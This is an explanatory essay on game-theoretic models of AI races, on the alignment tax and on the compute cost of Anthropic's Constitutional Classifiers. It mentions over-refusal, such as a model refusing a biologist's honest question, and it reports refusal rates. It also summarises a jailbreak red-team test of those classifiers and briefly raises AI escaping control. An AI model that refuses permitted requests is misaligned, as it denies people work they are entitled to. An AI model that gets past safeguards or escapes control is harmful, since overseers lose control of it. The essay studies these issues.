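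A bigger lead does make the leader safer in the race model, and in the public-information case the only other things that help are lower enmity and safety work that slows the project less. But the model's leader can use its lead only for safety, and it uses as much as it can because it would lose everything in a disaster. A real leader can spend the same months on customers, weapons or the next AI model. Rendall and colleagues make this objection to Aschenbrenner, who assumed that Washington would treat safety as an important goal once it was ahead. They see little sign of that in the Trump administration, and they also doubt that China would let the United States pull away without attacking first.

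A lead also has to last long enough to be useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing a model. They rate the companies' security at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 would hold off a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival that steals the leader's model catches up at once if it has the skill to use and improve the model, and the leader can then no longer pause while staying ahead.

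Aschenbrenner's plan has a further difficulty if dominance requires a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. They think a country may need a big gap to dominate its rivals, such as level 30 against level 15, rather than a single level at which it could suddenly dominate everyone one level below. In that case, any weeks of its lead that a country uses for safety are weeks it needs for dominance.

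The whole argument also assumes that a team can make its AI safer by taking more time. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI researchers understand their systems so poorly that well-meaning developers would fail along with the reckless ones, and it "doesn't matter who 'wins' the race." In the model's terms, no team could raise s much above zero however long it waited, so neither a lead nor a low k would help. This claim is about the present state of safety research, and it weakens as that research improves. But it does call into question an unstated assumption in the formula, where a finite k implies that a team can reach total safety by giving up enough speed.

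### Is there one prize?

In 2026, Donald Trump described AI as a contest with a single prize: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The race model makes the same assumption at full enmity.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that the race metaphor assumes a finish line that may not exist. It argues that being ahead in AI gives a country some marginal advantages, but that these don't justify abandoning the usual cost-benefit analysis. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, a set of slides on racing and cooperating, had already divided the supposed race into many competitions, over talent, business applications, emerging markets and military uses, so a country or company can lead in one and trail in another.

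If the objection is right, coming second is not so bad, which the model represents as low enmity (e). With public information and two teams, the risk depends only on e multiplied by k, so halving enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the amount by which safety slows a team down. At k = 0.1, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.2 lowers the risk from 9.7% to 2%. The objection is therefore an argument against the model's most alarming settings and is compatible with its structure.

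The usual reply is that AI may begin to improve itself, quickly turning a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such an explosion would also make it harder for any human to stay in control, and a country that lost control of its AI would not dominate anyone. This is a good argument against racing to win, but it is less reassuring about safety, because developers act on how valuable they believe winning to be. The Harris School of Public Policy at the University of Chicago describes a model that assumes firms see enormous value in being first. In that model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed when it has more competitors.

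Beliefs about the prize can also spread. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat talk of a race as a risk in itself, alongside the corner-cutting and conflict that a real race might bring. The race model takes enmity as given, so it can't represent a speech that raises it, but its formulas do show the effect of a rise. If enmity goes from 0.5 to 1, a leader two weeks ahead with six weeks of safety work to do drops from two thirds of its precautions to one third, even though the technology hasn't changed.

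### Does everyone share the disaster?

The shared disaster is the only thing in the model that makes anyone careful. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, thinks it gives people a better reason to slow down than they usually notice. Her *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) argues that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she compares developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't learn which is in its own horse from how hard the next city is pulling.

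Grace writes that developers may be going as fast as they can even though speed doesn't serve their own selfish interests. She compares this to a hall full of chess champions playing chess, which is not a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. The race model is compatible with her point. At k = 0.1, a team that skips all its precautions because it thinks it is in a sprint is acting against its own interests, unless its rival is very close or the team itself is very weak.

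The sharing may be incomplete, however. Grace notes in a 2023 TIME article that the payoffs for one player can differ from those for society as a whole. A company that causes a catastrophe short of extinction might keep part of its gains while others bear the harm. Suppose a disaster takes away only a fraction b of the winner's prize, and there are n teams at full enmity with no information. A team that trims its full precautions by a small ε wins an extra kε of the races, each worth 1, and loses bε in the 1/n of races it was going to win anyway. It therefore has no reason to trim if k is at most b/n. With two teams and k = 0.1, b can be as low as 0.2. At k = 0.5, b must be 1, which means the winner loses everything. So when safety slows teams only a little, even a developer that expects to escape most of the damage can have no reason to trim its precautions.

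Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different problem, which is that no single developer's precautions can prevent much of the danger. Besides an AI that escapes control, they list misuse of an obedient AI to seize power, a war started to stop a rival from getting AGI, a build-up of smaller disruptions until society breaks down, and a slow handover of decisions to machines. Making the AI do what its owner wants addresses only the first of these. A team could reach s = 1 by its own standards and still be attacked by a frightened rival. These dangers can also arise long after the first AGI, whereas the race model determines whether there is a disaster only once, when a team wins. Both points suggest that the model understates the risk for a given s, and add to the reasons why winning may not be worth much.

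### Safety that speeds a team up

Subtracting s also assumes that precautions never speed a team up. The formula can easily account for Miles Brundage's objection that safety and capability may support each other. If each unit of safety speeds a team up by g and slows it down by k, the score becomes c − (k − g)s. When g is larger than k, even the most hostile rivals take every precaution, because skipping any would slow them down.

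Some precautions save at least as much time as they take, and developers in a hurry will adopt those anyway. They gain speed only by skipping the others, so k should measure only the delay those cause. Brundage's point therefore makes the problem smaller without removing it, as long as some useful precautions only slow a project down. Rendall and colleagues state flatly that developing AGI without regard for safety is "faster and easier" than developing it safely, citing an earlier paper on AI timelines. That may well be true, but the claim doesn't include an estimate of how much faster, and the table above shows that the amount is what matters.

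Supporters of racing argue that slowing down would also slow safety research across the field, because more capable systems give researchers something realistic to study and may do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to learn from it. They add that testing for danger is of little use to a developer that can't stop when it finds some. An estimate of k should therefore account for the repair or pause that a bad result calls for, as well as the time the test takes.

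### Leaving the race

The race model lets teams choose how careful to be but not whether to build, so some team always finishes. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) objected more generally to treating building as a given. One response to the fear of a machine that could destroy humanity is to build a safer one first. Grace argued that, while it remained unclear how dangerous such machines were, trying to prevent them from being built at all was at least worth considering. In *TIME* she wrote that if uncoordinated incentives do create a trap, "the winning move, where possible, is to leave the game." People can talk, make commitments, check on each other and lobby governments for rules.

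A team that leaves the race on its own lets the others win, so the objection is only as strong as the prospects for coordination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that those prospects are good enough. They build up the payoffs for two countries in steps. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
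|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Coming first may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The last row is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate.

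In the third row, racing is still better for a country if its rival races and no worse if its rival holds back, so a cautious government would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that racing is no longer strictly dominant, but this is less of an advance than they suggest. Their case against racing depends on the last step, where the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. They justify that increase by the gains they expect from joint safety research and from agreements with verification and penalties, which would have to be negotiated first.

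They ask readers to rely only on the order of the numbers. If the numbers in the last row are taken literally, holding back is the better choice once a country thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race. They also argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved freely between laboratories and countries. They leave open that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is, the 1 for "both race" may belong below the 0 for holding back alone, and a country would do better to hold back even if its rival is certain to race.

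## Later models that put time into the race

Many later models let the race run over steps or months, so rivals can respond to each other or safety research can catch up. A few still have each team choose its precautions once, as in the race model, but change how much those precautions set the team back. A model's results depend largely on how it assumes precautions set a team back.

### A race of many steps

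*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into W steps. A safe team completes one step per round and pays a cost c for precautions each round. An unsafe team avoids this cost and completes v steps per round (the paper writes s for this speed), so it needs only W/v rounds. Each round also brings in income b from products, which two competing teams share in proportion to their speed. The first team to complete every step wins a large prize B, and teams that finish together split it.

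Unsafe teams run two risks. In any round, someone may discover the missing precautions, with probability f, and the team then earns nothing from its products in that round. There is also a probability q that a team which always skips safety suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Before that second risk, a team's income from products in each round is:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
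|---|---|---|
| Safe team | b/2 − c | (1 − f)b/(v + 1) + fb − c |
| Unsafe team | (1 − f)vb/(v + 1) | (1 − f²)b/2 |

Averaged over the rounds, the prize adds a further B/(2W) for each of two safe teams, vB/W for an unsafe team racing a safe one, and vB/(2W) for each of two unsafe teams. An unsafe team keeps its total only with probability 1 − q.

Han and colleagues don't assume that teams work out their best strategy. They follow a population of 100 virtual teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. When the prize is large and close, product income and the cost of precautions hardly matter, and two thresholds decide the outcome. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if B/(2W) is more than (1 − q)vB/(2W), which means

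q > 1 − 1/v.

Safe play spreads only if it earns more on average against both kinds of rival. A safe team gets no prize against an unsafe one, so B/(2W) alone has to exceed (1 − q)(vB/W + vB/(2W)), which means

q > 1 − 1/(3v).

Between the two thresholds, all the teams would be better off if everyone were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.

For example, if unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Take a disaster risk of 60%, a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 steps. Leaving out the small product income, the average earnings per round are:

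| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and unsafe play takes over the population. At a disaster risk of 90%, the unsafe team's earnings fall to 15 and 7.5, and safe play takes over. Han and colleagues also tried a strategy that starts out safe and then copies the rival's last move. It doesn't make safe play win in a short race, because the team falls behind in the first round and can then only match its rival's speed.

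The size of the speed advantage has little effect on whether carelessness spreads. Unsafe play spreads at any disaster risk below 70% if skipping safety makes a team 10% faster, and below 89% if it makes a team three times as fast. This is because the teams are equally able and luck plays no part, so the unsafe team wins the whole prize however narrow its advantage. In the race model, this would correspond to a µ close to zero. A model without leads can't show how much safer a race becomes when precautions take less time.

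Han and colleagues also warn that regulation can do harm. They advise against enforcing safety below the lower threshold, where two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones. But this result depends on averaging earnings per round, which rewards unsafe teams for collecting the same prize sooner. If the prize counted once, two unsafe teams could never gain from it by taking risks. The calculation also covers only the racers' own earnings. An extension spreads the disaster among the competing teams but still leaves out harm to everyone else.

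When the prize is very distant, speed matters less and detection matters more. In a race of a million steps, with b = 4, c = 1, v = 1.5 and a 50% chance in each round that unsafe play is discovered, safe play spreads at any risk of disaster. Yet two unsafe teams would earn more than two safe ones if that risk were below a third, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in such cases. The same reservation about outsiders applies here.

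In that model, every team is equally likely to compete with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead vary how many competitors each team has, but not how skilled the teams are. When each team competes with its four neighbours on a grid, the results barely change. When a few teams have very many connections and most have few, unsafe play becomes much rarer under almost all the conditions they simulated. They conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry by intervening with a well-connected minority. However, their simulations use 100 to about 1,000 teams, and a contest among three or four frontier developers has no comparable network.

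### Paying for safety with computing power

Time is not the only thing that safety uses up. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning. It may also make the system harder to make safe, and the number θ measures by how much:

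performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

odds of no disaster = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B are constants, while α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to extra computing. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, the odds fall by 16% if θ = 1.5 and rise by 19% if θ = 0.5. Cheaper computing therefore makes a race between identical developers more dangerous when θ is greater than α/β, and safer when θ is smaller. The paper doesn't estimate θ for any real system, so it doesn't show which case applies.

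Subsidies can backfire for a similar reason. A very large subsidy to one developer makes the race safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy may only intensify the contest. Subsidizing the more careful developer can also reduce overall safety if that developer thinks safety is only somewhat harder to achieve than its rival thinks it is, because the rival cuts back on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer at many settings but did not prove them mathematically. They also assumed that developers value performance only as a way to win. A developer that values progress for its own sake might spend even a huge subsidy on going faster.

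In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each developer's total resources are also limited, so anything a firm spends on speed is unavailable for safety. When more firms share the same industry resources, they shift towards speed, which raises the risk of disaster. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This cannot happen in the 2013 model, where a team's worst payoff is zero. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

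### Waiting for safety to catch up

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety requires nothing from a firm except waiting. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

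A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival races loses more growth than this, (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the effective hazard, a constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the model's actual risk.

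- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), all-out racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, where either outcome is possible. If the rival will never stop, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing on, a difference of only 1.5% but enough to keep the race going. If the rival would also slow down once it had caught up, the leader would do better to wait. Both firms prefer pacing in this middle range, but they may still race because each expects the other to.

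This result is more hopeful than Han and colleagues' for short races, where copying the rival fails. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits continue indefinitely and a firm that cheats can't finish the game before its rival responds, so the threat of a permanent race is enough to keep both firms pacing, provided both prefer pacing to racing forever.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing, though it doesn't always eliminate the racing equilibrium. The weakest part of the model is its assumption that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A pause would also slow the threshold's rise if safety researchers need more capable systems to study, as supporters of racing argue. It might instead speed up that rise by freeing staff and computing for safety work.

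### Three labs and a growing stock of safety knowledge

Few of these models measure time in months or computing in real quantities. Gan (2026) tries to do both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a single-author preprint from November 2026. Its inputs are scenario values, not estimates.

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5% to safety research. Total computing doubles every six months, however the lab divides it.

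Capability grows with the square root of the computing that goes into research, so four times the computing only doubles the pace. More capable systems also help with the research, which makes it ten times as productive by the end. For a lab that keeps its research share x constant, the length of the takeoff T in months follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

With x = 0.5, this gives 18 months. With x = 0.25, it gives 22.1 months, so a lab that halves its research share arrives only about four months later. The square root reduces the effect of the cut, and the lab has more computing at each later stage than it would have had at full speed.

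Under the same formula, a lab that took the smaller precaution of moving 5% of its computing from capability research to safety would arrive about 18 days later, and its safety research would move 21% faster. The delay is small because the transfer uses up only computing. Gan's formula doesn't include a round of tests that holds up everything else.

Safety knowledge S accumulates every month, even when capability research stops. It reduces the danger at all later stages, so the rate of catastrophe at any moment is

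(danger from the current system + danger from making it more capable) × e^(−S).

A year of safety research at the usual 5% share cuts this rate to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed and puts three quarters of the total hazard in the second half of the rise in capability, which at that speed takes only about the last three months.

### The value of a month of delay

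In this model, a lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends longer exposed to dangerous systems. The value of a month is the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. At full speed, extra knowledge removes hazard worth 10.8% a month and longer exposure adds back 2.6%, leaving about 8.3% after rounding. One month of delay for every lab would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to roughly 73%.

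If safety knowledge didn't accumulate, a month of delay would only add exposure to risk, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The case for delay in Gan's model therefore depends on safety research making steady progress, and nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

The labs compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys everyone's stake. Each of the N labs accounts for 1/N of the danger, and a lab considers only that share when it chooses its speed.

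Under a common rule, all labs slow down together and nobody's chance of the prize changes. Delay is then worthwhile as long as a month is worth more than the discount rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A racing lab demands much more, because it sees only 1/N of the reduction in danger and also loses ground in the contest. It accepts a month of delay only if the month is worth at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

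where κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, κ = 7.5% a month and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%. That is 33 times what the common rule requires.

| Arrangement | Share of computing for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
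| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first months of delay help most. Going from 18 months to 30 removes 28 percentage points of risk, or more than two points a month. Going from 30 months to 69 removes another 41 points, or about one a month. Even if governments would tolerate a common rule for only a year, it could therefore achieve about 40% of the total reduction.

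The 69 months are the best choice for the labs' joint profits but may not be the best for society, because the calculation leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what the public loses in a catastrophe. A research share of 0.06% is also nearly a complete halt, which would be very hard to enforce for almost six years.

Gan's result on open source conflicts with Bostrom's worry that openness removes the leader's slack. If all labs published their capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and the race would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But Gan's labs are identical and have no lead to use for safety, so the model leaves out the benefit that Bostrom feared losing. In practice, labs would also publish late and omit some findings, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

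### One lab's restraint

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut their shares from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three labs adopted the rule's share, the risk would fall to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar fraction. If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

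When a single lab slows down, most of the drop in risk comes from removing the danger that lab itself posed. Even if its rivals didn't slow down at all, the risk would fall to about 61%, because the slow lab accounts for a third of the danger and nearly all of that third disappears. This result depends on the assumption in Gan's model that each lab adds its own share of the danger. In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careful team that drops out of contention doesn't remove any danger of its own.

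With this reduction, the slow lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. If it halved its research share instead and its rivals stayed at full speed, its chance would fall only to about 27%. So in this model, the claim that careful developers lose the race is true of near-total restraint but much weaker for moderate restraint.

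A voluntary agreement to slow down wouldn't last in the model either. Once the labs have all slowed to the common pace, a month of delay is worth only 0.25%, and each lab gains by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain such an agreement because they watch each other and retaliate. Gan's labs can't retaliate because each chooses one research share for the whole period. This matters for policy because Gan's pessimism about pledges comes partly from that assumption.

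### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the American president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

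In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from arriving early. The accord can still reduce risk if the audits lead to more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would take computing from customers and raise their research share from 50% to 75%. If the labs followed a common rule on speed with the same safety share, the risk would fall to about 4%.

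Better safety research produces a similar response. If each month of it yielded 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed. But the labs would speed up because the danger was lower, which would bring the risk to 66% and still leave most of the gain.

The finding about the accord follows from the model's design, in which only a lab's research share affects its speed. Gan doesn't model the audits. If an auditor's report led a company to postpone a training run, that would slow the company down, even though the accord doesn't require the postponement.

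### What Gan's numbers depend on

The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing into research. The 18-month race is therefore an assumption of the model, and the 69 months are a result.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. A month of delay for racing labs is then worth 1.7% instead of 8.3%. Below a full-speed probability of about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because the labs would exceed a 50% research share even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5% to 10%, but expects the right number for the model to be higher because those figures aren't conditional on a rapid takeoff.

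A longer takeoff changes the results less. If takeoff took racing labs 36 months, the common rule would stretch it to 84 months and leave a risk of 4%. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, the chosen race again stops being an equilibrium. If κ keeps its original value, the labs then put as much computing as they can into research.

In the main scenario, the contest for the prize accounts for most of the extra risk from racing, but its share depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each lab count all the danger it creates closes only 39%. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports having checked all the output.

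### A smaller prize

If the contest causes much of the racing, a smaller prize should slow it. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth three times what each lab has at stake apart from it. Cutting the prize to a third of its size, with κ unchanged, lowers the racing labs' research share from 50% to 8.4% and the risk from 75% to 49%. A windfall clause, a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits, would also shrink the prize. Bova and colleagues modelled such a clause, assuming, as the race model does, that safety slows a project down. In Gan's scenario, a pledge of two thirds of the prize would have the same effect as cutting the prize to a third if the labs placed no value on the donations. If they did value them, the race would slow by a different amount.

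Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also recommends sharing the prize, but for a more pessimistic reason. Tan models two players deciding when to deploy an AGI. Whoever deploys first takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both players equally. Because a player suffers the same harm whether it goes first or second, that harm doesn't affect the choice between them. Rational players then deploy even when they expect to lose by it on average, under conditions Tan calls the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Giving the loser a large enough share of the prize can eliminate it, as can private liability equal to both players' combined losses.

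Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, danger makes restraint easier. The disagreement comes from what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan's players assume that the rival is speeding up, so waiting doesn't prevent the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger, because its rival is still behind and may stop when it catches up. The harm from a catastrophe also affects a team's choice in the race model, because the team can let a more careful rival win. Tan's argument is therefore strongest when both players are about to deploy equally dangerous systems and neither believes the other will stop.

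### When to build superintelligence at all

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His basic models leave out competition and treat the launch as a single decision. Delay makes the launch safer, but people keep dying of disease and old age in the meantime. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

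Bostrom's simplest calculation allows only two options, launching now or never. People have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by reversing ageing. Launching then increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of everyone dying below 97%. The 97% threshold depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years, and the calculation does not compare launching now with waiting.

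Once delay is an option, people should wait as long as safety improves quickly enough. With the same life expectancies and constant death rates, another year of waiting is worthwhile at a 20% risk if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points. At a 75% risk, a reduction of about half a point is enough, because an early launch would probably kill everyone. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero when the initial risk is low. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress lowers the risk too little to justify waiting.

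In the basic model, valuing the near future more lengthens the optimal delay, and a better quality of life after the launch shortens it. The largest omission is future generations. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist, and notes that very long delays can be best if one also counts everyone who might live later. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

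However, Bostrom's reasoning supports more patience than a racing lab would show. By his figures, a month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by about 0.2%. Gan's common rule requires a similar reduction, 0.25%, although that number comes from a commercial discount rate and Bostrom's comes from human death rates. Gan's racing labs would delay a month only for a reduction of 8.3%. If delay reduced danger as quickly as Gan assumes, someone who cared only about the lifespans of people now alive would also want to slow the labs down by several years.

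## What safety work costs in computing and performance

The race models assume that safety work puts a project at a disadvantage. Researchers who try to measure the disadvantage of a safe AI system compared with an unsafe version of the same system call it the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, with making it popular. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) expected the added time to come from extra code, extra testing and having to avoid the fastest way of doing some things.

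LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Alignment Tax* uses the term for the extra developer time, computing and money needed to make an AI system safe, and for any performance lost in the process. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to the loss of all the system's performance.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. A development tax is the effort and expense of the safety work, such as researchers' hours and payments to human raters. A time-to-deployment tax, the only one of the three that is itself a delay, is the calendar time needed to make a pretrained model safe enough to release.

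Leike suggests expressing lost performance as computing. If the safer model can regain its old score by using more computing on each task, the extra computing is the tax. For a model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. For a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives 40%, but it should be 30%, since the first attempt isn't extra.

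### From computing to days

Extra computing can be converted into time because developers' supply of computing keeps growing. Suppose a precaution raises the computing a developer needs by a fraction p, and its supply grows by a factor G each year. With the precaution, the developer can do what it could have done without it after a wait of

ln(1 + p) / ln G years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

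Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, and that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Extra computing needed | Wait if supply grows 5× a year | Wait if supply grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 38 days |
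| 23.7% | 48 days | 85 days |
| 100% | 157 days | 276 days |

The fivefold rate suits precautions that increase the computing needed for training, and the slower rate probably better suits those that increase the computing needed to run a finished model. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold for training, which puts the 48-day lag between 43 and 56 days. A developer whose precautions always require 10% more computing stays 22 days behind where it would have been and doesn't fall further behind, as long as growth continues at the same rate.

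If the developer has spare chips or can rent more, the precaution costs only money and doesn't delay training. Otherwise the developer may have to take chips away from training. Suppose half its chips serve users and half train models, and serving users now takes 23.7% more chips, which it takes from training. It could wait 61 days for its stock of training chips to recover, if that stock grows fivefold a year. It could also train for longer on the remaining chips, so that a 90-day run would take 118 days. Developers do lengthen their training runs, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018 to longer runs.

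Other effects of safety work have no obvious equivalent in days of delay. If a model refuses to answer a biologist's honest question, more chips won't produce the answer, and the developer may lose the customer. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways.

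### Screening prompts and answers

Anthropic has published unusually clear figures for one precaution, its Constitutional Classifiers. These are AI models that screen users' messages and the main model's answers, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To train them, Anthropic writes a list of rules, the "constitution", and has a language model generate examples of allowed and forbidden text. The classifier for answers scores each answer as it is generated and can stop it before it is finished.

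Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to try to break a prototype safeguard, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A second version, which was not part of that human test, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed 23.7% more computing and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests.

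A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the amount of computing required. Their system first applies a probe, which is a simple formula, to the main model's internal activity. The main model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no computing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier that reads the question and answer together. They compared this design with a version of the older system and with two intermediate designs.

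| System | Computing overhead (older system = 100%) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

If the older system added 23.7% to the computing required, the newer one, at 3.5% of that, adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar overhead of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In the table of waits, this reduces the delay from 85 days to about 4. Leike thought that even a 10% overhead might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch models so easily. Only the older system exceeds that level.

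In the direct comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. That is a much smaller improvement than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

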